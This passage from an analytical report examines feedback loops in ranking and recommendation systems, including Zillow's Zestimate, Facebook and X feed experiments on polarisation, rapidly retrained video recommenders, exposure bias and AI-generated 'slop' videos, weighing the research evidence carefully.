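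Even a constant upward push makes prices rise endlessly only if each round's excess carries over in full. If only part of it carries over, prices settle at a higher level, as the bicycle video's lead did.

NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate*, a summary of newer research, also offers some evidence against the assumption about underestimates. It reports that undervaluation may lower a home's sale price. The same research finds that the Zestimate benefits buyers and sellers on average, because it reduces uncertainty enough to outweigh its errors.

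The March 2020 check does not fully answer the objection because, as Silaghi and colleagues point out, the disturbance came from outside the loop, not from a wrong estimate. A better test would identify homes whose estimates rose or fell after a software update, then compare later sale prices for the two groups and their neighbours. Fu and colleagues estimated a single effect for both rises and falls in estimates.

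### What would settle the disagreement

Fu and colleagues keep people's response to the estimate constant in their simulation, whereas Malik and Manzoor let the response grow as the reported error falls. This largely explains why their conclusions differ.

Malik and Manzoor found that reliance on the Zestimate changes with the width of the displayed range. In an earlier version of their study, *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (2022), Fu, Jin and Liu report that listing prices depend more on the estimate in cities that do not require disclosure of sales and in more varied neighbourhoods. Yu, in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 sales around Philadelphia and found that people rely more on the estimate when private information makes it harder to agree on a price. None of these studies shows that people in the same market rely on the estimate more over time because the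 loop has reduced its reported error.

The losses from Zillow's home-buying business don't settle the question either. According to Stanford GSB, the company was bidding above its model's predictions for standard homes before it announced $569 million in write-downs.

Zillow could run a direct test by hiding its estimates for randomly chosen homes. If the hidden estimates had a larger error than the visible ones, that would mean reliance on the estimates makes their published accuracy look better than it is. Repeating the test each year would show whether the difference was growing. Malik and Manzoor discuss this approach but warn that buyers might draw conclusions from a missing estimate or look up estimates for neighbouring homes instead. They also doubt that Zillow has much incentive to correct the problem, since a small reported error probably attracts visitors and advertising revenue.

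Outside researchers could repeat Fu and colleagues' measurements around later software updates to see whether the 0.081 figure has risen. They would need copies of the estimates Zillow displayed at the time.

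## Engagement ranking on Facebook and X

News sites, political parties and ordinary users can change what they post in response to a social media feed, much as home sellers change a price in response to the Zestimate. A feed can therefore drive one feedback loop through its readers and another through its publishers. Researchers have run good experiments on readers, but the evidence on publishers is thinner, and the best-known evidence comes from leaked company documents.

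### What Facebook changed in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", ranking posts that people discuss with friends and family above those they read or watch passively. Hagey and Horwitz described the scoring in a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, even if it was angry. Facebook then adjusted these points for the relationship between the people involved.

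According to the internal documents behind the article, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and blamed the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, then head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the system rewarded divisive material.

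These documents are good evidence of what publishers believed and told Facebook, but weaker evidence of what the ranking caused. A party has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaigning. Polish politics might also have become more negative anyway, and the estimate has no comparison group to rule that out.

Facebook later reversed parts of the change. In spring 2020, it stopped boosting political and health posts based on how widely it expected people to reshare them. That September, it cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero, as Merrill and Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. This finding doesn't show whether publishers changed what they wrote.

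The company therefore took more than two years to correct the problem, even though its staff had recorded the parties' complaints by 2019.

### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the newest posts from accounts those people followed. The algorithm favoured emotional posts that attacked the other political side, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Readers did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. The audit recorded immediate reactions, so it can't show whether anyone's views changed permanently.

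*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison made in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. But entertainment accounts' share of the feed grew more than activists' share did, which means that much of the space news lost went to material with no obvious political effect.

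Whether hostility itself attracts engagement is less clear. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, engagement ranking spreads hostility mainly by spreading political posts. However, the posts came from feeds that X's model had already ranked. Hostile posts that few people liked may never have reached those feeds, which would distort the comparison.

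### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Facebook's owner, Meta, gave randomly chosen users a feed that put the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) covers about 23,000 Facebook users from late September to late December. People with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

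One of the main outcomes was affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters. Researchers often measure it by asking survey respondents to rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and comparing the ratings.

Cunningham (2023) reviewed this experiment and two others from the same project, one that removed reshared posts and one that showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. All three changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and none of the effects was statistically significant. For comparison, affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years.

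Cunningham argues that the experiments could not have detected a substantial contribution by social media to that rise. They changed each participant's feed but not the feeds of friends and family, and the survey came only six weeks later on average. He guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. Multiplying an effect of 0.03 standard deviations by 20 gives 0.6, about half of the rise. He thinks the results are also compatible with social media having caused all of it, though the true effect would then have to be near the top of the experiments' margin of error.

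He nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause. Polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it rose most among the groups least likely to be online. Polarisation did not rise consistently in other countries that took up social media.

Researchers also dispute what the chronological feed was compared with. After the November 2020 vote, Facebook introduced emergency ranking changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, show that these measures reduced the misinformation seen by the control group. For part of its duration, the study therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. This objection applies most strongly to conclusions about how much misinformation the normal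 algorithm shows. It also makes the null result on attitudes harder to apply to an ordinary year, but it isn't evidence of an effect.

### Switching the ranking on

Most people in the 2020 experiment had already used Facebook's algorithm for years. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that its influence might persist after it was switched off, so they tested the effects of switching an algorithm on as well as off. In summer 2023, they paid active X users in the United States to use either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

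Among that quarter, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. Views changed by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero but clearly different from the −0.12 that an equal and opposite effect would have produced. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

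The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed, and those accounts kept shaping their feeds after it was turned off. About 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8% of those who did not switch. Their chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts, would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. If this explanation is right, turning the algorithm off after years of use is a poor way to measure its effects.

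The switch-on result calls for caution because it rests on about 1,200 people, only 556 of whom supplied the lists of accounts they followed. The participants had also chosen the chronological feed themselves, and people who do that may react to an algorithm differently from other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality. The shift also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, so it may depend on what X happened to promote in 2023.

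They also point to a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook for a month reduced political polarisation. Cunningham is less convinced by it, because about half of the effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and people who have left Facebook naturally see less of the news that circulates there. The experiment's two measures of feelings towards the parties did not change significantly.

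### Changing the mix of posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects could cancel out, producing a null result. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of hostile political content. Participants installed a browser extension, a small program that can rearrange a web page before the user sees it. A language model scored each political post for eight warning signs, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs. Such posts made up about 11% of the average participant's feed.

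The experiment took place on X in summer 2024 and included 1,256 people. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts down the feed for some of them and added more for others. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, with uncertainty ranges that nearly reach zero, but they are reassuringly similar in size and opposite in direction. While people were using the feed, anger also fell by about five points on a 100-point scale in the first group and rose by about five in the second, but the change was no longer detectable in the survey afterwards.

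In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, similar to the one that Stray, Thorburn and Bengani proposed in 2023. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, they used a browser extension to show 9,386 people either their normal Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that challenged party stereotypes. The fifth added news from a balanced set of reputable outlets.

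On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points, which would reverse about two and a half years of the long-term American increase. The researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

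The polarisation result is modest evidence by itself, since it was one of ten main outcomes and only just statistically significant. But all five alternatives had effects in the same direction. The result is also compatible with the 2020 experiments, which found no effect. According to Cunningham, those were designed to detect effects of 0.032 standard deviations or more, so they would probably have missed an effect of 0.027.

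The two browser experiments also give a rough check on the loop through readers. Months of treatment did not have a much larger effect than seven days. They should have if warmer feelings led people to click on friendlier posts, which led the platform to show them more such posts, with a loop gain above one. The experiments used different rankings and measured slightly different things, so the comparison is not conclusive, but nothing in their results suggests a runaway loop in individual readers.

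More surprisingly, the alternatives cut daily desktop use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. If X's ranking had been the best possible for holding attention, changing it should have reduced use. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares when they removed most of the hostile posts. So a company may be able to show less hostile content without losing much engagement, as Facebook apparently did when it stopped counting the angry emoji.

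### Does attention change what people post?

A feedback loop can run through publishers only if people respond to attention by posting differently. One widely repeated figure is that people who go viral post 183% more per day in the following month. It comes from Srinivasan's *Paying Attention* (2023), which analysed more than two billion posts on Reddit, where most users are anonymous and the site doesn't pay them.

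Srinivasan compared Reddit users before and after their first viral post with users who had written an ordinary one. A post counted as viral if it got at least 21 upvotes (Reddit's version of likes) after subtracting downvotes, which about a fifth of posts do. The viral group's output rose by 0.068 posts a day from a base of 0.037, or from roughly one post a month to three, so the increase was large in percentage terms but small in absolute terms. It was largest at first and then faded. On TikTok, where fame and money may also matter, he found a rise of 190% among about nine thousand video makers.

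Some of this could be because people go viral when they are already becoming keener on the site. Viral users started posting slightly more in the two days before they went viral. To rule this out, Srinivasan ran an experiment in which automated accounts added comments written by a language model to randomly chosen Reddit posts. Three extra comments led people to post about 15% more over the next week. Six had no effect on average, apparently in part because readers suspected bots and voted the comments down. He also cites a large Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues (2016), in which 10% more likes and comments caused people to create 0.7% more posts.

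These numbers allow a rough estimate of loop gain. On Reddit, one viral post leads to about two extra posts over the next month. The gain is 0.4 if a fifth of those go viral, and would reach one only if about half did. In the Facebook experiment, the gain is 0.07 if 0.7% more posts attract 0.7% more feedback.

Both estimates assume that success does not make the next post more likely to succeed. A growing following could raise the gain, while competition for readers' limited time would lower it. On this evidence, attention makes people post more but does not set off endless growth. Srinivasan also found that more than 500 upvotes raised output about as much as 21 did, so the response levels off quickly.

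In *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, Munger doubts that such figures mean much, because a "post" is not a stable unit like a dollar and the numbers could change at any time or differ on another platform. This is a good reason to be careful about applying a Reddit figure to newspapers. Munger also argues that producers are easier to influence than their audiences, since they can watch thousands of reactions arrive within minutes. He thinks attention drives a reinforcing loop that stops only at an outside limit, such as the number of people in the world. The flat response above 21 upvotes is evidence against such a loop in the amount people post, but it is not evidence about the tone of their posts.

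The tone of posts is more relevant to the fears about Facebook's 2018 change. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets and found that people whose outrage attracted more likes and shares tended to express more of it later. In two experiments with 240 people in simulated social networks, rewarding outrage with likes also led to more outrage. The Twitter data record real behavior, but changes in the users' lives or in the news may also have affected it. The experiments isolate the effect of likes, but in an artificial setting with little at stake. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it plausible that likes teach people to express outrage.

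The studies of individual users don't cover professional publishers, who have editors, reputations and, increasingly, payments tied to views, as with AI-made videos. These studies suggest how publishers might respond to a ranking model, but the main direct evidence about publishers is still the complaints in Facebook's documents.

### Why experiments on readers miss publishers

Suppose hostile posts would make up 10% of what publishers write if everyone had a chronological feed (the numbers here are invented). Engagement ranking rewards such posts, so publishers have learned to make them 20% of their output. The ranking then raises their share to 22% of what an ordinary user sees.

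Researchers now switch a few thousand people to a chronological feed. Those people still see 20% hostile posts, because publishers write for the millions of users whose feeds haven't changed. The researchers measure a difference of two percentage points, but if the platform dropped engagement ranking for everyone, the difference would eventually be 12 points. Extending the experiment from six weeks to six years would not reveal this larger difference, because the experiment includes too few people for any publisher to notice.

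This problem resembles the bias in A/B tests whose two versions learn from the same logs, except that here the two groups share publishers. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2026 experiment. They expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than they measured, partly because creators would adapt to it. This is reasonable, but they cannot test it with their data.

If publishers in the same invented example would have written 20% hostile posts under any ranking, the experiment would again find a difference of two points, and switching everyone would also make a difference of only two. A null result is therefore not evidence for the loop, because the experiment gives the same result whether or not ranking affects what publishers write. Anyone who claims that the effect through publishers is large needs separate evidence that ranking changed what publishers wrote.

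Even a real feedback loop through publishers need not keep growing. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* notes that readers go elsewhere when they get bored with recommendations that are too similar, or when journalists follow audience figures too closely to surprise them. This creates a correcting loop. Limits on the content can also stop the growth. If the Polish party's estimate is right, its share of negative posts rose from 50% to 80%, so it could have risen by only another 20 percentage points. If the change lasted, it would be amplification by the definitions above and a serious change in the country's politics, but it would not be unstable.

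Researchers could look for such a shift in old posts. Many publishers used both Facebook and Twitter in 2018, and only Facebook introduced the new scoring that January. If these publishers' Facebook posts became angrier than their Twitter posts in the following months, and the gap narrowed after Facebook reduced the rewards for anger in 2020, that would be much stronger evidence than the parties' complaints. The test would probably understate the effect, because publishers often post the same material on both sites, so angrier headlines written for Facebook may have appeared on Twitter too.

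## Video feeds retrained within minutes

Publishers may take months to adapt to a new ranking, but a ranking model can adapt to its viewers much faster. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at the Chinese technology company ByteDance that updates its live model at intervals of minutes, well within the once-a-day limit that Gilbert and colleagues gave the same year. ByteDance uses the system in BytePlus Recommend, a recommendation service for other businesses.

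### From a swipe to a changed model

When an app built on Monolith shows someone the bicycle video, the system writes data about the viewer and the video to one queue, and whatever the viewer does next to another. A program called a joiner matches the two by a key unique to each request to produce a training example. Some actions, such as buying a product, can come days later, so the joiner keeps unmatched records on disk.

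Training servers adjust the model as the examples arrive, then copy the changes to the servers that rank items for users. The whole model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes. But most of it is tables with a row of numbers for each user, video or other item, and only a small fraction of the rows change in any minute, so the training servers copy just those. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100,000 changed rows take up about 400 megabytes. The remaining parameters, which determine how the model combines the rows, change slowly, so Monolith copies them once a day.

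Retraining can therefore update what the live model has learned about a particular video within minutes, but changes to how it weighs different kinds of information take a day. So the faster updates should matter most when a single item's popularity changes suddenly.

*TWIN* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that had 346 million daily users at the time. Kuaishou's training system used each viewing record within eight minutes, and the live system received new parameters every five minutes. One person's viewing could therefore affect other people's recommendations after about 13 minutes, and this cycle could repeat roughly 110 times a day. Both companies may have changed their systems since 2023.

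Even with rapid updates, a long viewing history may keep one evening's viewing from taking over a person's feed. Kuaishou's model searches tens of thousands of videos in a person's history for the 100 most relevant to the video it is scoring. The average user had watched about 14,500 videos in six months, so a typical day's 134 made up less than 1% of that history. However, another part of the model uses only the latest 50 videos, which the average user watched in less than half a day.

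### What faster updates improve

Liu and colleagues tested update frequency on two advertising datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one (50% for random guessing).

The first test replayed a week of public ad-click records. The model trained on the first five days, then worked through the last two in order, predicting the clicks in each stretch before training on it. Without updates, its AUC was about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised it to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78% and every half-hour to 79.80%. Chang and colleagues consider a 0.05% improvement in AUC large enough to matter commercially at Kuaishou, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates gained only about half that. Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend the shortest possible interval, though they did not test any below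 30 minutes.

A replay also cannot contain a feedback loop, because the clicks have already happened and the model's predictions can't change which ads people saw. The test shows that recent data help a model keep up with changing interests, which is a good reason to retrain quickly, but it doesn't show what happens when the model helps to change those interests.

In the second test, which ran for seven days on live traffic, an advertising model that trained continuously had an AUC 14% to 18% higher than one trained in batches. This gain is much larger but harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues do not say how old the batch model's data were. In a live system, a model also influences the clicks that engineers use to judge it, so some of the improvement may have come from changing what people clicked rather than predicting it better. Neither test measured satisfaction or the variety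 of what people saw.

### What the logs leave out

Every training example in Monolith starts with something the system showed to a user, so its logs contain no evidence about videos the system never showed. This gap, described earlier, is called exposure bias.

Fast updates leave less time to collect that evidence. If the first dozen viewers of the bicycle video happen to dislike repairs, a feed that updates within minutes may stop showing it almost at once. With daily retraining, the video would collect a full day of views before the first update.

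To save memory, Monolith also gives an item its own row only after it has appeared a minimum number of times, which engineers set for each model. Liu and colleagues argue that rare items hardly affect the model's quality. But they measure quality on what the system showed, and rare items make up little of that, so a model could be wrong about most obscure videos and still score well.

The system does correct for a different distortion. People ignore far more items than they click, so engineers discard many of the ignored examples before training. A formula then lowers the model's predictions to compensate, but it can't recover reactions to videos that nobody saw.

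### Popularity by chance

*Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2021) simulates how gaps like these affect popularity. The simulation has 4,000 people and 200 items, and each person has a fixed, hidden chance of accepting each item. In every round, the recommender offers each person one item they haven't seen, records whether they accept it and retrains on all the answers so far. The recommender starts with answers for only 0.1% of person-item pairs, or about four per item.

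When the recommender always offered the item with the highest predicted chance of being accepted, an item's popularity varied widely between runs. Halfway through, the same item could be a hit in one run and a flop in another. Popularity also reflected people's preferences less well as they accepted more items for reasons unrelated to the items themselves.

Burghardt and Lerman explain the result with an even simpler recommender that stores one number per person and one per item. It ranks items in the same order for everyone, and that order can vary greatly with the initial data. An overrated item is soon offered often enough to show that people don't like it, but the error in an underrated item's score remains until the recommender offers that item.

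These swings fit the definition of instability above, because small differences at the start lead to very different results. In the simulation they are temporary, since everyone eventually sees all 200 items, which evens out exposure. Users of a real feed never see everything on it. Kuaishou's users posted about 45 million videos a day, so the effects of an unlucky start could easily be permanent.

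### Random recommendations and reweighting

One remedy is exploration, which means sometimes recommending an item at random to learn how people react. In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, this reduced the model's error almost as much as making every recommendation random. Items' popularity became more consistent between runs and closer to people's hidden preferences. People also accepted more items, because better predictions made up for the random recommendations that people rejected. But this increase was very small in a version where people's unrelated reasons for accepting items varied at random.

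Random recommendations provide little data about each video on a large platform. If Kuaishou had given 1% of its 46 billion daily plays to random picks from that day's uploads, each new video would have had about ten views. Liu and colleagues cite ten appearances as typical of items too rare for a model to learn much about. The average user would have seen one or two random videos a day, which is probably tolerable, but collecting a more useful amount of data would require showing users more of them.

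Random picks can also be poor or harmful. Burghardt and Lerman suggest choosing them from a screened or already popular set. Screening seems sensible, but choosing only popular videos would exclude the videos that lack data.

Another remedy is to reweight the data. Suppose a platform has 1,000 repair fans and 1,000 other users. It shows the bicycle video to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. Half of the fans who are shown the video watch it, as do a tenth of the others. The logs contain 460 views from 1,000 showings, a rate of 46%, although only 30% of all users would watch the video if shown it. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each record by the probability that the system would show the video to that person. The 450 views by fans then count as 500 and the ten views by others as 100, which gives 600 views among 2,000 users, the correct 30%.

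Reweighting fails if the feed never shows the video to the others, because there are no records to reweight. If the feed shows it to one in a thousand of them, one person's reaction stands for a thousand people's, and the estimate becomes very unreliable. Reweighting therefore works best alongside some exploration. A feed that updates every few minutes would also have to record the probability of each recommendation when it is made, since that probability may soon change.

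### Variety over time and across users

Exposure bias can concentrate demand on a few items even while each person's choices become more varied. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues found both effects in a simulated shop whose recommender retrained every month (*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, 2025). *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, a 2026 paper by largely the same researchers, calls the gain in individual variety illusory. It simulates two years of choices with eight recommenders, starting from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 Last.fm users.

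Both papers measure variety with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if a person buys each of their products equally often and approaches 1 if one of many products accounts for nearly all their purchases. The main setting in both simulations is the adoption rate, the probability that a person chooses from the recommendations instead of independently.

In the 2025 simulation, the average individual Gini after two years was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the recommender. By this comparison, recommendations increase variety. The 2026 paper finds a similar pattern, weaker for Amazon and stronger for Last.fm. But it also finds that the individual Gini rises steadily over the 24 months at every adoption rate, so variety falls over time.

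The two findings are compatible. In this example with invented Gini values, people who follow recommendations more often buy a more varied mix than others in both months, yet everyone's purchases become less varied from the first month to the second.

| Adoption rate | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* reports similar rises in the Gini at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. Its results therefore do not establish its conclusion that the feedback loop narrows people's choices over time. Comparing the adoption rates gives better evidence of what the recommender does, because only the influence of recommendations changes between them.

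Some of the decline in variety may come from how the simulation models independent choices. Simulated people choosing for themselves draw 40% of their options from their most frequent purchases and another 40% from popular items, which creates a feedback loop even without a recommender.

The measure itself may also contribute to the rise. Suppose a shopper buys coffee half the time and ten other products 5% of the time each. After two purchases, the shopper's Gini is always zero, because they have bought either one product twice or two products once each. After 100 purchases in those proportions, it is about 0.41. If the simulation counts purchases cumulatively, as its definitions suggest, some of the rise would happen even if shoppers' tastes didn't change.

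A lower Gini doesn't necessarily mean people discover anything new, either. With one recommender, SpectralCF, Last.fm users spread their listening more evenly, but mostly among artists they already listened to.

There is clearer evidence that sales across the whole shop became more concentrated. In the Amazon simulation with SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for total sales rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. The effect on Last.fm was much smaller.

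Much of this difference between recommenders may have been predictable before the loop began. The three that concentrated Amazon sales most had recommended only 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of the products in initial tests, compared with 39% to 71% for the other five. A company could measure this share before releasing a model.

In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly as the simulation went on. This looks more like amplification than instability, although growth in a measure that cannot exceed one must eventually slow in either case. Neither paper shows whether faster retraining would change the result. Barlacchi and colleagues expect that it could and leave the question to later work.

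### Preference amplification

In these simulations, recommendations change what people see and choose, but a feed might also change what they like. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), by three researchers at Facebook and one at Harvard, analyses this possibility. The researchers assume that people's tastes drift slightly in the direction the system predicts. If the system predicts that someone will like a video, the person likes it a little more than predicted, and if it predicts dislike, a little less.

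The true chance that a person likes a video then changes as the system updates its prediction. In a version of their model with a single video, when the system predicts a 62% chance, the true chance is 79%. The system raises its prediction to 66%, but by then the true chance is 83%. After another update, the prediction is 70% and the true chance is 84%.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process never reaches a stable point if the person has any initial preference, under a mild condition on the variety of the videos. The system's internal scores keep growing, but they can grow very slowly because the assumed drift fades as preferences get stronger. In the single-video version, the prediction reaches 81% after ten updates and about 90% after 100. They do not prove how fast the scores grow in general.

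The proof shows what would happen if tastes drifted in this way, but it doesn't show that they do. The drift formula also applies to every video, including those the person has never seen, so simulated tastes can change without any exposure, which is hard to defend as a description of real viewers.

In simulations of users already inclined towards problematic videos, the feed recommended more and more of them, even when they made up only 0.1% of the available videos. Recommendations narrowed faster when the system chose its top-scoring videos more consistently, and more slowly when it made smaller updates to its model of the user. A company that retrains every few minutes could therefore limit the narrowing by making small updates, much as small steps kept some of the loops in the earlier mathematics from overshooting.

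Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They looked for people whose recommended videos over a week had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these people, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the normal ranking. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less borderline material, and their likes, comments and other interactions increased by up to 2%. Facebook's summary of the research gives the increase as 2%, without the "up to".

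This is good evidence that the normal ranking was showing these people more borderline material than was best even for engagement. It doesn't confirm the drift theory, because the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed. The system could have treated curiosity or inertia as a lasting interest. The widening gap between the groups is consistent with lower exposure gradually weakening a loop, but people returning to the app at different times could also have produced it.

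### How to test for changing tastes

Burghardt and Lerman used simulated people because real data can't show whether someone would have chosen an item the system never offered. Barlacchi and colleagues say that their simulated shoppers ignore prices and brand loyalty. More detailed simulations could include these, but researchers would still have to assume how strongly people respond to repeated recommendations.

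A platform could test directly whether repeated exposure changes users' tastes. It could show fewer bicycle videos to randomly chosen users and reserve a few places in everyone's feed for random videos. After several months, it would compare how often the two groups watched the bicycle videos in those reserved places. If users with the normal feed watched more of them, repeated exposure had probably changed their tastes. If both groups watched them equally often, even though the normal feed had filled with bicycle videos, only the recommendations had narrowed.

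The same method could test the effect of retraining speed by updating the model every few minutes for some users and once a day for others. Each version would need to train only on its own users' data to avoid the shared-data bias described earlier.

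## AI-made videos and songs paid for by attention

A feed that quickly learns to favour one kind of video matters more when producers can make an almost endless supply of that kind. Generative AI, software that makes pictures, sound or text on request, has made this nearly possible for some videos and songs. Platforms that pay per view or per play give producers a reason to use the software.

### When a cheap video pays

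In an invented example, a platform pays $1 per thousand views. The bicycle hobbyist spends $50 on each video and breaks even at 50,000 views. A competitor uses AI to make cartoons about a talking bicycle for $0.50 each and breaks even at 500 views.

At that price, the competitor can find out what works by uploading many variants. Suppose one cartoon in 200 gets 100,000 views and the others get 100 each. A batch of 200 costs $100 and earns about $120, most of it from the hit. At the hobbyist's cost per video, the same batch would lose almost $10,000. The competitor then copies the cartoon that the ranking promoted. If one copy in 20 becomes a hit, the average copy earns about $5, ten times its cost.

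This is a reinforcing loop, in which revenue from views pays for more uploads of whatever got views. The audience's time limits it. If people watch such cartoons ten million times a day, producers share $10,000, which covers 20,000 cartoons at $0.50 each. If producers upload more than that, the average cartoon loses money. If the cost per cartoon falls to $0.05, the limit rises to 200,000 a day, so uploads can multiply while viewing stays the same.

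The extra uploads still cause some harm, because a platform has to show a new video to a few people before it can judge it. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025) notes that platforms reportedly use a small test group for this. With 100 test views each, 200,000 cartoons would need 20 million views a day, twice as many as the audience supplies. The platform would have to shrink its test groups, including the one for the hobbyist's next video, and chance would have more influence on which videos succeed.

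In the economic model that Chen and colleagues analyse, a platform funded by advertising shuts out the least able creators, because viewers who get too little from their feed start to ignore it. But the model assumes that the platform observes quality perfectly and that effort makes a video better instead of producing more videos, and both assumptions are less plausible for cheap AI cartoons.

The model also gives a reason for paying creators. A platform that can't pay them has to reward them with attention, so it shows popular videos to people who have no interest in the topic. A platform that can pay them stops doing this if advertising is lucrative enough compared with the value that creators place on attention.

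### Kapwing's tests with new accounts

Some widely reported counts of AI-made videos come from Kapwing, a company that sells online video-editing tools. According to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, 104 of the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's short videos) in a new account's feed in October 2025 were AI-generated. In a similar test on TikTok in May 2026, described in *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing staff classed 294 of the first 500 videos as AI slop.

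The YouTube report defines AI slop as careless, low-quality material produced automatically to farm views and subscriptions or sway political opinion. It separately counted 165 videos as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical videos that may or may not involve AI. On TikTok, staff counted as slop videos with obviously AI-generated pictures, plus low-quality compilations whose script and voice-over clearly came from AI. That rule would include a careful history film with AI pictures but might miss a realistic fake.

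Each test used a single account. A feed that reacts within seconds may serve more AI videos to a tester who pauses to classify them, and Kapwing doesn't report how long its staff watched each one. The different definitions and the seven months between the tests could also explain part of the gap between 21% and 59%. Kapwing gains publicity from a striking result, another reason for an independent repeat. A stronger audit would run many accounts on a fixed script and have several people classify each video.

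Even a perfect count would not show that the ranking favours AI videos. Kapwing writes that only Google can tell whether the algorithm or the number of uploads is responsible for its YouTube result, although SlashGear's *Study Shows Nearly A Quarter Of YouTube Videos Fed To New Accounts* took that result to mean that the system intentionally exposes new users to slop. The number of uploads alone could explain a lot, since TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025.

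Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos featured on TikTok's pages for popular tags. Slop made up 57.4% of children's videos and 35% of those about science and education, but less than 2% of those about fitness, music or fashion. Cost is a plausible explanation, because a cartoon needs no real person on camera and a fashion video usually does. The new account's share of slop, 59%, was higher than that of any category. TikTok's ranking may favour slop for new users, but TikTok also selects the videos on its tag pages, so they are a poor measure of what people upload.

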